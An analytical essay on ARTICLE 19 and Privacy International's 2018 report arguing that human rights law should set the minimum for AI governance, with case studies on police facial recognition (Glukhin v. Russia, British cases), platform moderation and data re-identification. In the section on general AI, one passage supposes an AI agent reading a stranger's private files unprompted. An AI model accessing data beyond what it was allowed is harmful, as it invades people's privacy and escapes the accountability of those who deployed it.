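# ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International's 2018 Case for Governing AI by Human Rights Law

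## What the 2018 report argued and recommended

*Privacy and Freedom of Expression in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is a report of about thirty pages by ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, two human rights organisations based in London. It examines how artificial intelligence (AI) affects privacy and free expression. Its main claim is that every law, technical standard and ethics code on AI must meet the minimum set by international human rights law. Here, that law means the treaties under which states owe people such rights, and the rulings and comments that interpret them. An ethics code is a set of principles for AI that a company, profession or government adopts and that no court or regulator enforces.

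ARTICLE 19 was founded in 1987 and is named after the article on free expression in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Privacy International, founded in 1990, investigates government surveillance and how companies exploit personal data, and has taken part in privacy cases in American, British and European courts. The two organisations published the report on 23 April 2018, according to a notice of the same title by Statewatch (2018). The primary author was Vidushi Marda, a legal researcher at ARTICLE 19. Jackson (2018) interviewed her about the report a few months later in *Vidushi Marda on Civil Society, Artificial Intelligence*. The organisations call the report a "scoping paper". They wanted to define terms, describe how AI affects free expression and privacy, survey existing rules and offer "initial suggestions". Their evidence comes from press reports and other people's research.

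The 2018 report's central demand was that respect for human rights standards be the minimum requirement for developing and using AI. ARTICLE 19 had already asked a House of Lords committee on AI for this in September 2017. The committee later issued a 200-page report that never mentions human rights, as David Kaye, then the UN's independent expert on free expression, complained in a footnote.

That footnote is in Kaye (2018), *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression*, his August 2018 report on AI to the UN General Assembly. He covers much of the same ground as ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International and cites them four times. The Toronto Declaration, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, came out between the two reports and applies human rights law to discrimination. Amnesty International and Access Now prepared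 it and launched it on 16 May 2018 (Access Now, *The Toronto Declaration*, 2018). Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, counted the April report among 84 sets of ethical principles or guidelines for AI, which is slightly odd because the report criticises how little such guidelines can enforce.

### The law behind the argument

Under Article 19 of the Universal Declaration (1948), everyone may hold opinions and may seek, receive and impart information. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty, turns this into an obligation for the states that have joined it. The right to hold an opinion is absolute. The right to express one is not, and a state may restrict it if the restriction passes what lawyers call the three-part test. Kaye gives the fuller account of the parts. Suppose a government wants to block a website:

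- The restriction must have a basis in law, and the law must be public, clear and precise. A minister who gets the site blocked by telephoning the internet provider fails here.
- It must pursue a legitimate aim, and the Covenant lists them: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health, morals. Sparing the minister embarrassment is not on the list.
- It must be necessary and proportionate, meaning the least intrusive measure that would do the job. Blocking a whole newspaper over one unlawful article fails if taking down the article would be enough.

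Article 12 of the Declaration and Article 17 of the Covenant protect people against arbitrary interference with their privacy, family, home or correspondence. ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International apply the same test to privacy, though in that chapter they name its parts as legality, necessity and proportionality. The difference is small, because nobody can judge whether a measure is proportionate without knowing its purpose. The UN Human Rights Committee made this link in *Toonen v. Australia* (1994), when it held that interference with privacy must be proportional to the end sought. The two organisations conclude from the test that mass surveillance is disproportionate, while targeted surveillance may be lawful if it passes every part.

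All of this concerns states, but companies build most AI. The main text for companies is the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not a treaty. Under the Principles, states must protect people's rights against abuse by business, companies should respect those rights, and victims need a remedy. Kaye explains what respect would require of a company that uses AI: a public policy commitment, checks on what harm a system does or could do ("due diligence"), steps to prevent that harm, continuing review, and accessible ways for people to get a wrong put right. ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International mention the Principles only in footnotes, and their main text says little more than that the human rights framework is "also relevant" to AI outside the state. This gives little support to a claim that covers companies' codes as well as governments' laws.

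### The argument, step by step

The two organisations begin by arguing that privacy and free expression depend on each other. People need privacy to think and work out what they want to say, and they need free expression to develop a sense of who they are. The chilling effect links the two rights in practice, because people speak or act less freely when they think someone is watching or may punish them. Marda told Jackson, "if you know you are being watched, you alter your behavior accordingly." This link is important to the argument because it makes every surveillance tool a problem for free speech as well as privacy, even when no one censors anything.

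ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International argue that AI already affects both freedom of expression and privacy. On expression, they point to search engines and social networks that rank and filter what people see by criteria they never learn, and to moderation software that may censor minorities because nobody trained it on their slang. On privacy, they borrow the legal scholar Ryan Calo's phrase that machine learning can "derive the intimate from the available". It can guess a person's health, sexuality or politics from location data or social media likes, and their mood from the rhythm of their typing. It can also identify people in anonymised data. They cite a 2015 study by French computer scientists in which knowing two of the apps on a person's phone was enough to re-identify 75% of users in a dataset, and knowing four was enough for 95%. Facial recognition can likewise identify people in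 the street. They also discuss profiling, the automated processing of data to analyse or predict things about a person, which by 2018 already influenced who got credit, jobs and housing.

According to Marda, people have little chance to object to any of these uses. A designer decides what a system should look for, someone collects the data, and someone builds a statistical model on both, all without the knowledge of the person concerned. She told Jackson that her question about transparency was often not how an algorithm works but the more basic one of when anyone is applying AI to her at all. A person who uses Facebook one day and applies for a loan the next cannot tell whether their Facebook use affected the application.

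The third step is about existing law, and here the organisations argue against two opposite mistakes. One is to suppose that AI is so new that no present law fits it. The other is to demand rules for the technology as such, regardless of where anyone uses it. In their view existing law applies, but with holes in it, and their examples are good:

- The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect a month after the report, restricts decisions with serious effects on a person only if the decision is "based solely" on automated processing. How much human involvement takes a decision outside the rule was still in dispute.
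- Data protection law covers data about an identifiable person. It does not cover the privacy of groups, or software that reads the lips of passers-by without learning who they are.
- Data protection laws often exempt national security, which is where some of the most intrusive uses are.
- Strict rules for medical records do little when a company can infer an illness from browsing history or card payments. In the United States, many new credit-scoring tools had escaped the statute on credit reports.

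The middle two are the clearest examples of what appealing to human rights law adds. The Covenant's right to privacy has no exemption for national security, so security measures must still pass a test. The right also applies whether or not a dataset names anyone.

The fourth step concerns ethics codes. ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International call it "commendable" that industry was putting money and effort into the subject. They single out a standards project at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional body behind the Wi-Fi standard, and the Partnership on AI, which five large technology companies had set up. ARTICLE 19 was involved in both, as a member of the Partnership and a co-chair of working groups in the IEEE project. Codes can help a company obey the law or do better than the law requires. But most had no means of enforcement, and the organisations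 argue that without strong institutional backing, codes cannot work well and "can even be counterproductive".

ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International conclude from these steps that human rights should be "the floor and not the ceiling". Companies and professions may adopt higher standards than the treaties set for states, but not lower ones.

There is a gap between the last two steps of the argument. The organisations object that nobody enforces ethics codes, but their remedy concerns what the codes contain. A company could copy Article 19 of the Covenant into its principles word for word and its users would still have no one to complain to. The floor therefore also needs a demand for oversight, which the organisations make in much vaguer terms. Kaye's version has the same structure. He calls ethics codes a possible complement to human rights commitments but "not a substitute" for them, and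 then lists audits, impact assessments and complaint procedures separately.

### What the report asks for, and of whom

ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International make six recommendations. One, addressed only to states, is to review whether existing laws protect people against the new threats to privacy and expression, and to amend them if they don't.

The report makes two recommendations to both states and companies. First, they should ensure that all AI research, development and use at least respects, promotes and protects human rights standards, and that laws, ethics codes and technical standards meet the same minimum. This includes identifying which systems are "human rights critical", a term the organisations modelled on "safety-critical", which engineers use for systems such as electricity grids and water supplies. The organisations apply the term to uses of AI that can seriously affect people's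 rights, but they do not offer a definition or a list. Second, states and companies should ensure accountability and transparency, chiefly by giving civil society a meaningful part in writing standards, regulation and industry guidelines. They should also attach "strong accountability and oversight measures" to any framework that is not binding.

The other three recommendations are for civil society groups like the two that wrote the report. These groups should engage further, with a detailed understanding of the technology, who develops it and where it is used. They should collect case studies of human rights critical AI worldwide. They should also build coalitions and networks of expertise, since universities and industry had led the debate until then. The case studies were needed because, Marda told Jackson, one of the first problems to come up in meetings with governments and companies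 was "we don't have enough evidence". People might worry about police use of AI in Malaysia, for example, but they could do little about it without knowing exactly what the police were doing.

The recommendations include no prohibitions, deadlines, regulator or penalties. The organisations note that experts had proposed national AI regulators and that no country had adopted the idea, but they do not discuss it further. They call mass surveillance disproportionate, which makes it a violation by their own test, but they do not recommend that states stop it. They also do not say who should decide whether an ethics code meets the threshold.

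Some of this vagueness is excusable in a scoping paper, but others made more definite recommendations within weeks. The Toronto Declaration said that states should not use "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can properly scrutinise, in high-risk contexts. It said companies should submit systems that carry a significant risk of abuse to independent audit, and should not deploy a system if the risk is too high or impossible to reduce. Kaye asked governments to assess the effect on human rights before buying or deploying an AI system, and to have outside experts audit it regularly afterwards. He asked companies to let a human review users' complaints. A ministry could more easily tell whether it had done what Kaye asked than whether it had "ensured accountability and transparency".

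### The decision to leave general AI out

ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International limit their report to narrow AI, meaning systems with human-like abilities in a restricted domain such as chess. They define artificial general intelligence as a system with intelligence across multiple domains that can learn new skills and may surpass people, and they judge it to be "at the very least, decades away, if not entirely implausible". Their only source for this judgement is a 2016 magazine essay by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. They also claim, without citing a source, that popular talk of general AI "misdirects attention and funding" from present problems to "hypothetical dystopian scenarios".

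The report is about present harms and did not need a forecast to justify it, but the organisations included one, and its "entirely implausible" is hard to defend by late 2026. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every environment in it and the leading AI models scored under 1% (*ARC-AGI-3*, March 2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

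"Decades away" is less clearly wrong if one sets a high standard. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050, assuming it happens this century.

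The claim that talk of existential risk from AI distracts from present harms has persisted for years. Editors at *Nature* repeated it in 2023, when they told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and *Big bang, low bar* is partly a reply to them. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 Americans and Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI as a catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single newspaper style so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely those outcomes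 were within ten years, and how much they would matter, though only the third experiment used all these measures.

The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, worry about those harms should have fallen. Instead, ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the smaller increase was not significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. In the second experiment, the headlines did lower ratings of how much present harms would matter by 0.42 points out of ten, just short of significance after adjustment (p = 0.051), but the larger third experiment did not reproduce the drop. Participants in the third experiment, who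 rated every kind of outcome, also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to cause them.

This is fairly good evidence that reading about doomsday does not make people care less about bias or lost jobs, at least in the minutes afterwards. But ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International were complaining about money as well as attention, and their claim about money remains neither supported nor refuted. A reader can worry about two things at once, but a foundation cannot give the same money to two projects, and a parliamentary committee has limited time. Hoes herself was careful on this point, telling the University of Zurich for *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that long-term risks are "not automatically" discussed at the expense of present ones.

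Campaigners may have a better reason to lead with present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they report that public concern about AI rises with talk of jobs, relationships and mental health, and that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised people for long.

Most of the legal argument does not depend on the forecast. A judge can apply the three-part test by examining an interference's legal basis, its aim and its effect on the person, without any view on how intelligent the system is. The minimum that human rights law requires stays the same as AI improves. The gaps in data protection law also remain, and the one concerning inference widens because a better model can infer more from less data.

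The advice that journalists keep their coverage to "the issues at hand" depends on the forecast, because it is good advice only if general AI is remote. Less obviously, the report's assumption that people decide how AI is used also depends on the forecast. In nearly all of the report's examples, a government or company has used a tool on somebody, and a court can ask that government or company to justify itself. Kaye makes the assumption explicit when he writes that humans "always determine the application and use of AI outputs". But an AI agent pursuing a harmless goal might read a stranger's private files without being told to. Nobody would have chosen the interference, so a court would have no aim to weigh. The Guiding Principles would still apply to the company that released the agent, which should have looked for such harms beforehand, but a company's responsibility under the Principles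 is much weaker than a state's obligation under a treaty.

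## Facial recognition and a protester in Moscow

Facial recognition software measures a face in a photograph or video and compares the result with stored images to identify the person. Police can run it on old footage, or on live cameras that check everyone who walks past against a list of wanted people. ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International expected it to change how much people could count on anonymity in public. They warned that it lets police identify someone without the suspicion they would otherwise need, and that people who feel watched may stay away from protests. They argued that any state interference with anonymity must pass the three-part test, and that mass surveillance fails it while targeted surveillance may pass.

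### The 69% figure

In their 2018 report, ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International wrote that machine learning systems had identified "around 69% of protesters" who wore caps and scarves to cover their faces. They cited a May 2016 *Guardian* article about FindFace, an app that matched photographs of strangers to profiles on the Russian social network VKontakte. Privacy International's short summary of that article, *Facial recognition app may end public anonymity in Russia*, gives the app's reliability as 70% and doesn't mention caps or scarves.

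The number almost certainly comes from Singh, Reddy and colleagues (2017), *Disguised Face Identification (DFI) with Facial KeyPoints using Spatial Fusion Convolutional Network*, which appeared more than a year after the *Guardian* article. They photographed 25 people aged 18 to 30, not protesters, in ten disguises and against eight backgrounds, and made two sets of 2,000 images, one with plain backgrounds and one with cluttered ones. Their software located 14 points around the eyes, nose and lips, measured the angles between them, and picked the undisguised face whose angles were closest. It chose from five faces that always included the right one, so random guessing would have been right 20% of the time. For people in a cap and scarf, the software was right 69% of the time against plain backgrounds and 56% against cluttered ones. When they also wore glasses, those figures fell to 55% and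 43%.

A street looks more like the cluttered set, and police would be searching thousands of faces instead of five. The reference to protesters seems to have come from press coverage. Vice's *AI will soon identify protesters with their faces partly concealed* discussed what the research might mean for dissidents, though Singh told Vice he "was just trying to focus on criminals". The 2018 report's claim is therefore wrong as written, but its argument doesn't depend on that claim, since many people protest with their faces uncovered.

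### The case of Nikolay Glukhin

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist whom police had arrested eleven days earlier. The figure held a banner saying that Kotov faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. Photographs and a video of Glukhin appeared on a public Telegram channel, where the underground's anti-extremism police found them. Nothing in the pictures gave his name, but the police identified him in less than two days. On 30 August they arrested him at an underground station. He said the officers told him that facial recognition cameras had picked him out.

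Russian law allows a person to demonstrate alone without notifying the authorities, unless the demonstration involves a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court decided that Glukhin's cardboard figure was such an object because it had a prop, and fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283). After losing his appeal, he complained to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights. This regional treaty protects privacy in Article 8 and expression in Article 10, and has its own version of the three-part test. In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court unanimously found that Russia had violated both articles.

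Glukhin first had to show that the police had used facial recognition on him, and he had no document to prove it. Russian law did not require them to record their use of the software or to let him see any record. In their report, the police wrote only that they had identified him through "operational-search activities". The Court asked the Russian government directly whether the police had used facial recognition, and the government did not answer.

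The judges therefore relied on circumstantial evidence. The police had identified the protester very quickly from pictures that did not name him, and nobody had offered another explanation. The government had defended the arrest by citing a decree on cameras in the underground that could detect and identify "target persons", which the judges read as an implicit admission. OVD-Info, a Russian human rights project, had also described many cases in which police seemed to have used facial recognition on protesters and left it out of the case files. The Court accepted that the police had used the technology twice, first on the Telegram images and then on live camera footage to find him.

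This supports the 2018 report's claim that the effects of AI are difficult to study "unless a tangible harm occurs". Glukhin could infer from his arrest that the police had used facial recognition. A passenger whom the same cameras scanned and ignored would have had no such evidence to give a judge. Glukhin's inference also relied on the government's silence. If the government had denied using the software and said that an informant recognised him, his case would have been much harder to prove.

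ARTICLE 19 took part as a third party, an outside organisation that the Court allows to make submissions. Its *Third-Party Intervention* (2022) addresses the technology rather than the facts of the case. ARTICLE 19 argued that states often use facial recognition without any specific law and can repurpose databases built for something else. People cannot seek a remedy if they never learn that someone has processed their data. Journalists may lose sources, and peaceful protesters may stay home even if police are only looking for violent ones.

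ARTICLE 19 told the Court that untargeted use amounting to mass surveillance of public spaces "should never be allowed". It asked the judges for more modest guarantees rather than a ban on facial recognition. Under these guarantees, police should use the technology only where necessary and proportionate, and should not use the data for other purposes without consent. The systems should be secure and accurate, and people should have effective remedies.

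### How the Court applied the test

The first part of the test requires a basis in law. The Court rejected one of the statutes that Russia relied on because it covered searches for criminals, and Glukhin's offence was administrative. The other provisions gave the police some legal basis, but the judges had "strong doubts" about their quality, though they did not rule on the point. Russian law allowed the processing of biometric data, such as face measurements, "in connection with the administration of justice", which could mean any court proceedings. It did not limit whom police could target or for what purpose, and the government pointed to no procedure for authorising or supervising the searches.

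They also did not decide whether the police had a legitimate aim. They assumed in Russia's favour that the aim was to prevent crime, although Glukhin had not committed one.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia because its use of facial recognition failed the test of necessity. The court considered both uses of the software particularly intrusive, and held that live facial recognition needs the highest level of justification. The data also needed stronger protection because it revealed Glukhin's political opinions. The police could point only to his failure to give notice of the protest, and he had not blocked traffic, damaged anything or endangered anyone. The judges found no "pressing social need" to search for him in this way, and thought that doing so could discourage other people from protesting.

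Because the ruling rests on necessity, a government can't easily get round it by replacing a vague law with a clear one. Even a clear law that allowed police to search live cameras for people who demonstrate alone without giving notice would presumably have failed.

The Court ordered Russia to pay Glukhin €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs within three months of the judgment becoming final on 4 October 2023. Russia had left the Convention in September 2022. The Court could still hear the case because the events happened before then, but the government had sent it nothing since March 2022. In June 2022 Russia had passed a law under which it would not carry out the Court's judgments that took effect after 15 March 2022, so Glukhin is unlikely to be paid. ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International had objected to ethics codes because nobody enforces them, but nobody could enforce the Convention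 against Russia after it left either.

### The same test in Britain

British courts apply the same Convention, and police there obey the judgments. South Wales Police scanned Ed Bridges's face while he was shopping in 2017 and again at a peaceful protest against the arms trade in 2018. The software did not match him to anyone, and no officer stopped him. He sued, lost in 2019, and won on appeal in August 2020.

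In a later case, two High Court judges summarise what Bridges won (Holgate and Farbey, 2026, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*). The Court of Appeal held that the Welsh force's rules failed the first part of the test because they did not make clear whom officers could put on a watchlist or where they could use the cameras. Bridges lost on proportionality. The lower court had found the effect on him very limited, since the software compared his face with the list and discarded the data almost at once, without any officer seeing personal information about him, and the appeal judges agreed that the interference was proportionate. When ARTICLE 19 cited the case to the Strasbourg court, it reported that the judges had found the system unlawful but omitted their finding on proportionality.

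A police force that loses a case because its rules are vague can rewrite them. London's Metropolitan Police revised its facial recognition policy in September 2024, while facing a claim from Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker. In February 2024, its cameras had matched Thompson to his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring him. Officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The force later paid him a settlement over the old policy. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, then challenged the new one.

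They lost on 21 April 2026. According to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026), the policy allows live facial recognition in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect major events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be at a particular place. Before each deployment, officers must assess whether it is proportionate, including whether it might discourage lawful protest. The judges held that these rules were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

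The claimants' expert, Martin Utley, calculated that the crime hotspot rule would let police put cameras in 85% of the force's area, or 62% on a later calculation. Holgate and Farbey called the figures "unenlightening". The first part of the test is whether rules constrain the police, and a rule can constrain them even if it allows cameras in most of a city.

Police Professional's *MPS wins judicial review over use of LFR* (2026) reports the result as a victory for the force, whose commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, called the judgment significant. The victory covered only one part of the test, because Thompson and Carlo accepted that police could lawfully use the technology in some circumstances and did not argue that the policy was disproportionate. The judges therefore did not have to weigh the policy's effect on people, as the courts in *Bridges* had done for one man whom the software did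 not match. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, notes that this narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered.

Meanwhile the technology is spreading. British police use facial recognition under their general common-law duty to prevent crime, together with data protection law, a code of practice on cameras and their own policies. The courts have held that Parliament did not need to pass a special statute. Part of Croydon, in south London, now has a permanent camera system. Holgate and Farbey declined to consider what such systems might lead to, because that would be speculation.

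According to Collings's *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt Live Face Recognition* (2026), eight groups, including Liberty and Big Brother Watch, wrote to Nottinghamshire Police in August 2026 to oppose a planned roll-out of live facial recognition. By October the Home Office had published documents on using the technology for administrative immigration enforcement, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). The3million, a campaign group, warned that errors in official records could lead to the wrong people being flagged.

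The immigration plan looks more open to challenge under the Strasbourg ruling than London's policy does. The judges in *Glukhin* held against Russia the fact that the offence was minor and administrative, so a government that uses live cameras for civil enforcement will have to explain why it needs the most intrusive form of the technology. Its case would be stronger than Russia's, since it would not be seeking people out for protesting.

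### Whether the test can produce a ban

The police argue that live facial recognition finds wanted and missing people whom officers would otherwise walk past, and that it deletes everyone else's data immediately. False alerts are rare relative to the number of faces scanned. The Metropolitan Police recorded one for every 33,435 faces between 1 January and 10 September 2024. The chance that a given alert is wrong also depends on how many wanted people walk past, and that chance would matter more to someone in Thompson's position. Even the Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public body that supported the challenge to the London policy, accepts that responsible use can help to tackle crime.

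Campaigners for a ban reply that the cameras make everyone a possible suspect, and that fewer errors would not remove the chilling effect, because a protester may stay at home for fear of being correctly identified. They also doubt that use of the cameras will stay limited. In Moscow, for example, the decree behind the underground cameras was about transport security, but the police used them to find a man with a cardboard figure. By 2022 the city had more than 220,000 cameras with live facial recognition.

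The two sides disagree partly about what counts as mass surveillance. Police who use a watchlist are looking for particular people, but they find them by scanning everybody. The 2018 report distinguishes between mass and targeted surveillance, but its distinction doesn't settle which this is. Holgate and Farbey lean towards calling it targeted, reasoning that police have no interest in the faces of passers-by. The European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's data protection authorities, holds that identifying people remotely in public is by its nature mass surveillance. The Strasbourg court quoted the Board's view at length without adopting it.

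That court also declined to say whether facial recognition can be justified in general and considered only what the police had done with Glukhin's data. It never weighed the privacy of the other passengers whose faces the cameras must have scanned to find him. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, regards this as a missed opportunity and notes that the ruling gives little help to campaigners who want a complete ban.

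The criticism is fair, but the limit comes largely from the test itself. A judge who must weigh an interference against its purpose will decide differently when police are looking for a solo demonstrator than when they are looking for a kidnapped child. The test can still rule out a whole class of uses if their purpose is nearly always too weak to justify the interference. In 2020 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights recommended a rule of this kind, that states never use facial recognition to identify peaceful participants in an assembly. The reasoning in *Glukhin* comes close to that rule. A ban on all live facial recognition by police would go further, and is a decision for a legislature. This is consistent with the 2018 report, which treats human rights law as a minimum that lawmakers may exceed.

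The European Parliament voted for such a ban in June 2023 but dropped it in negotiations that December. The EU's AI Act instead prohibits police from using live biometric identification in public places except to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or a threat to life, and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand or, in an emergency, police must request approval within 24 hours. In London, the police approve their own deployments.

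The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025. It would bar police in an EU country from using live facial recognition to find someone in Glukhin's position, whose offence carried a fine or community service. The Act treats searches of recorded images as high-risk but does not ban them, and the Moscow police first identified Glukhin from recorded images.

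## Companies that remove posts and score people

The main difficulty in applying human rights law to companies is that the Covenant and the European Convention bind only the states that have joined them. The judges in Glukhin's case did not face this difficulty because the police running the cameras were part of the state. Nobody can sue Facebook at the European Court of Human Rights, and no UN committee hears complaints against a credit agency. The UN Guiding Principles address companies but create no legal obligations.

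An obvious objection to ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International's position is that the human rights standards they offer as a minimum are as voluntary for companies as the ethics codes they criticise. ARTICLE 19's follow-up paper, *Governance with teeth* (2019), has the same problem. In it, ARTICLE 19 complains that Google's AI principles "create no obligation or duty", but its first request to industry is that companies affirm their commitment to the Guiding Principles, and that would be another voluntary promise.

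The best reply is that the treaties oblige states to protect people from companies as well as from officials. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the Covenant, applied this to privacy in 1988. Its General Comment 16 requires states to regulate by law how public authorities and private bodies collect and store personal information on computers. ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International cite that comment in a footnote, but for a different point, so they leave out some of the strongest support for their position. On this view, human rights law binds companies indirectly, through the laws that treaties oblige states to pass.

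The reply is limited because a treaty leaves states a lot of freedom in how they protect people, and the three-part test does not fit private businesses well. In 2016 Facebook removed the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, then reversed its decision. A government that banned the picture would fail the test, but Facebook was applying a nudity rule to its own site, much as a newspaper may refuse to print a letter. The reply also assumes that the state is willing to protect people and able to write a good law.

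### Removing posts

According to ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, companies increasingly use software to enforce their terms of service, with people involved only in the final stages of review. Governments also press companies to police "harmful" or illegal material. A company may face a penalty for leaving an illegal post online but loses very little by deleting a lawful one, so it deletes when in doubt. Users notice this and begin to censor themselves. The reasoning is plausible, but they give no figures for how many lawful posts companies remove.

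ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International also argue that users have little chance of getting a removed post restored. They say that complaint procedures were unclear, and that a user who went to court had to rely on contract law and show that the company's terms were unfair, which is difficult. They add that the terms usually required the case to be heard in California. That last point was too broad for Europe, because EU law lets consumers sue in their home country whatever the contract says. In January 2018 the EU's Court of Justice had confirmed that the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems could bring his own claims against Facebook in Austria. Elsewhere the clause was an obstacle, since few people will hire an American lawyer over one deleted post.

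ARTICLE 19 gives an example from Myanmar. Before the army escalated its attacks on the Rohingya in 2017, local activists gathered evidence that Facebook was automatically blocking "kalar", a slur for Rohingya Muslims. The filter ignored context, so it removed posts in which people discussed the word, its history and how to reduce hate speech, while people who wanted to use it as an insult spelled it differently.

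If a government had ordered this block, its aim would have been legitimate, since the Covenant requires states to prohibit incitement to racial hatred. But the order would have failed the necessity test, because it silenced people who opposed the slur and barely hindered those who used it. Reviewers who could read Burmese would have done less harm and probably more good. The order would also have failed the legality test if no published rule covered the word.

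But no government had ordered the removals, so the reply about statutes fails here. Myanmar had not joined the Covenant, and the state that should have protected the Rohingya was attacking them. The Guiding Principles were written partly for such places. ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International quote Kaye's 2015 statement that a company's responsibility "exists independently of whether the State meets its own human rights obligations". Facebook therefore had a responsibility that nobody could enforce. It was also failing to deal with hate speech in Myanmar. In 2018 UN investigators called its response slow and ineffective, and a rule that only discouraged removal would not have improved it.

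### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, is the kind of statute the reply calls for. A platform that removes or hides a post must give the user a statement of reasons, including which law or term of service the post broke and whether software detected the post or made the decision. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the platform's answer, which can't be left to software alone. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute settlement body, certified by a national regulator, for free or for a nominal fee. The user can also go to court at any stage.

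This meets most of the 2018 complaints about remedies. The Act also requires companies to have due regard to users' fundamental rights, including free expression, when they enforce their own terms. EU law has thus made mandatory what the Guiding Principles only recommend, and regulators can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for violations.

The Act is weaker than this list suggests. A dispute settlement body cannot force a platform to restore a post, and the smallest companies are exempt from the complaint and dispute rules. Platforms also still have an incentive to delete posts, because they can lose their protection from liability if they know about illegal material and do not act quickly, while a single wrongful deletion carries no comparable risk. The Act still bars governments from requiring platforms to monitor everything their users post, a safeguard that ARTICLE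 19 and Privacy International wanted.

Appeals are also a poor remedy for a bad filter. If a filter like the one in Myanmar blocked 10,000 posts and 200 people appealed successfully, 9,800 posts would stay offline unless the company changed the filter. The number of decisions a platform reverses is weak evidence of how often its software is wrong, because people who appeal are not a random sample. The Act partly addresses this by making platforms report error rates for automated moderation. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also assess each year how their systems could harm fundamental rights, and reduce the risks they find.

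### From a list of apps to a person

ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International describe several harms to privacy that could all occur in a single loan application. Phone apps and household devices collect data without their owner's knowledge, which the organisations call data exploitation. A data broker links records from different devices to the same person. Software infers something the person never disclosed, such as an illness, and turns it into a score. A lender then refuses the loan automatically. The applicant may never learn which step went wrong, because the company keeps its method secret, the applicant lacks the technical knowledge to follow it, or the model is too complex for anyone to explain.

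The organisations slightly misdescribe their figures for identifying people by their phone apps, which come from Achara, Acs and Castelluccia's *On the Unicity of Smartphone Applications* (2015). The researchers had lists of apps from 54,893 Android users. They estimated what share of the app combinations found on at least one phone were found on exactly one. The share was about 75% for pairs of apps and almost 95% for sets of four. They made these estimates by sampling combinations at random, not by the "machine learning methods" that the 2018 report mentions.

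The percentages therefore describe combinations of apps, and people with many apps contribute far more combinations. The average user had 42 apps, which make 861 pairs, while the user with the most had 541, which make 146,070. Picking a person first and then two of that person's apps would select popular pairs more often, and Achara and colleagues note that it gives a lower figure. They also warn that their dataset was probably too small to predict the result for all Android users.

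A much larger dataset supports that warning. *Temporal Limits of Privacy in Human Behavior* (2018) covers 3,556,083 people and counts only the apps they used in a given month. Four random apps were enough to identify 21.8% of them, and choosing the four apps by popularity raised the figure to 91.2%. Someone who happens to know four of a stranger's apps will therefore usually fail to identify that stranger among this many people, but a company that can choose which apps to look for will usually succeed. The danger is real, though it depends more on the attacker than the ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International report suggests.

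An advertiser who already knows a few of someone's apps can use them to find the full list, although singling out a record does not by itself reveal a name. Earlier research that Achara and colleagues cite used such lists to predict people's religion, relationship status and whether they had small children.

Other inferences have much weaker support. ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International state as fact that typing patterns can reveal confidence, nervousness, sadness and tiredness. They cite a 2011 paper by Epp, Lippold and Mandryk, *Identifying emotional states using keystroke dynamics*, which used data from 12 people who reported their own feelings as they used their computers. The best classifiers were right 77% to 88% of the time. That is an interesting pilot result, but the sample is too small to show that the method works on the public.

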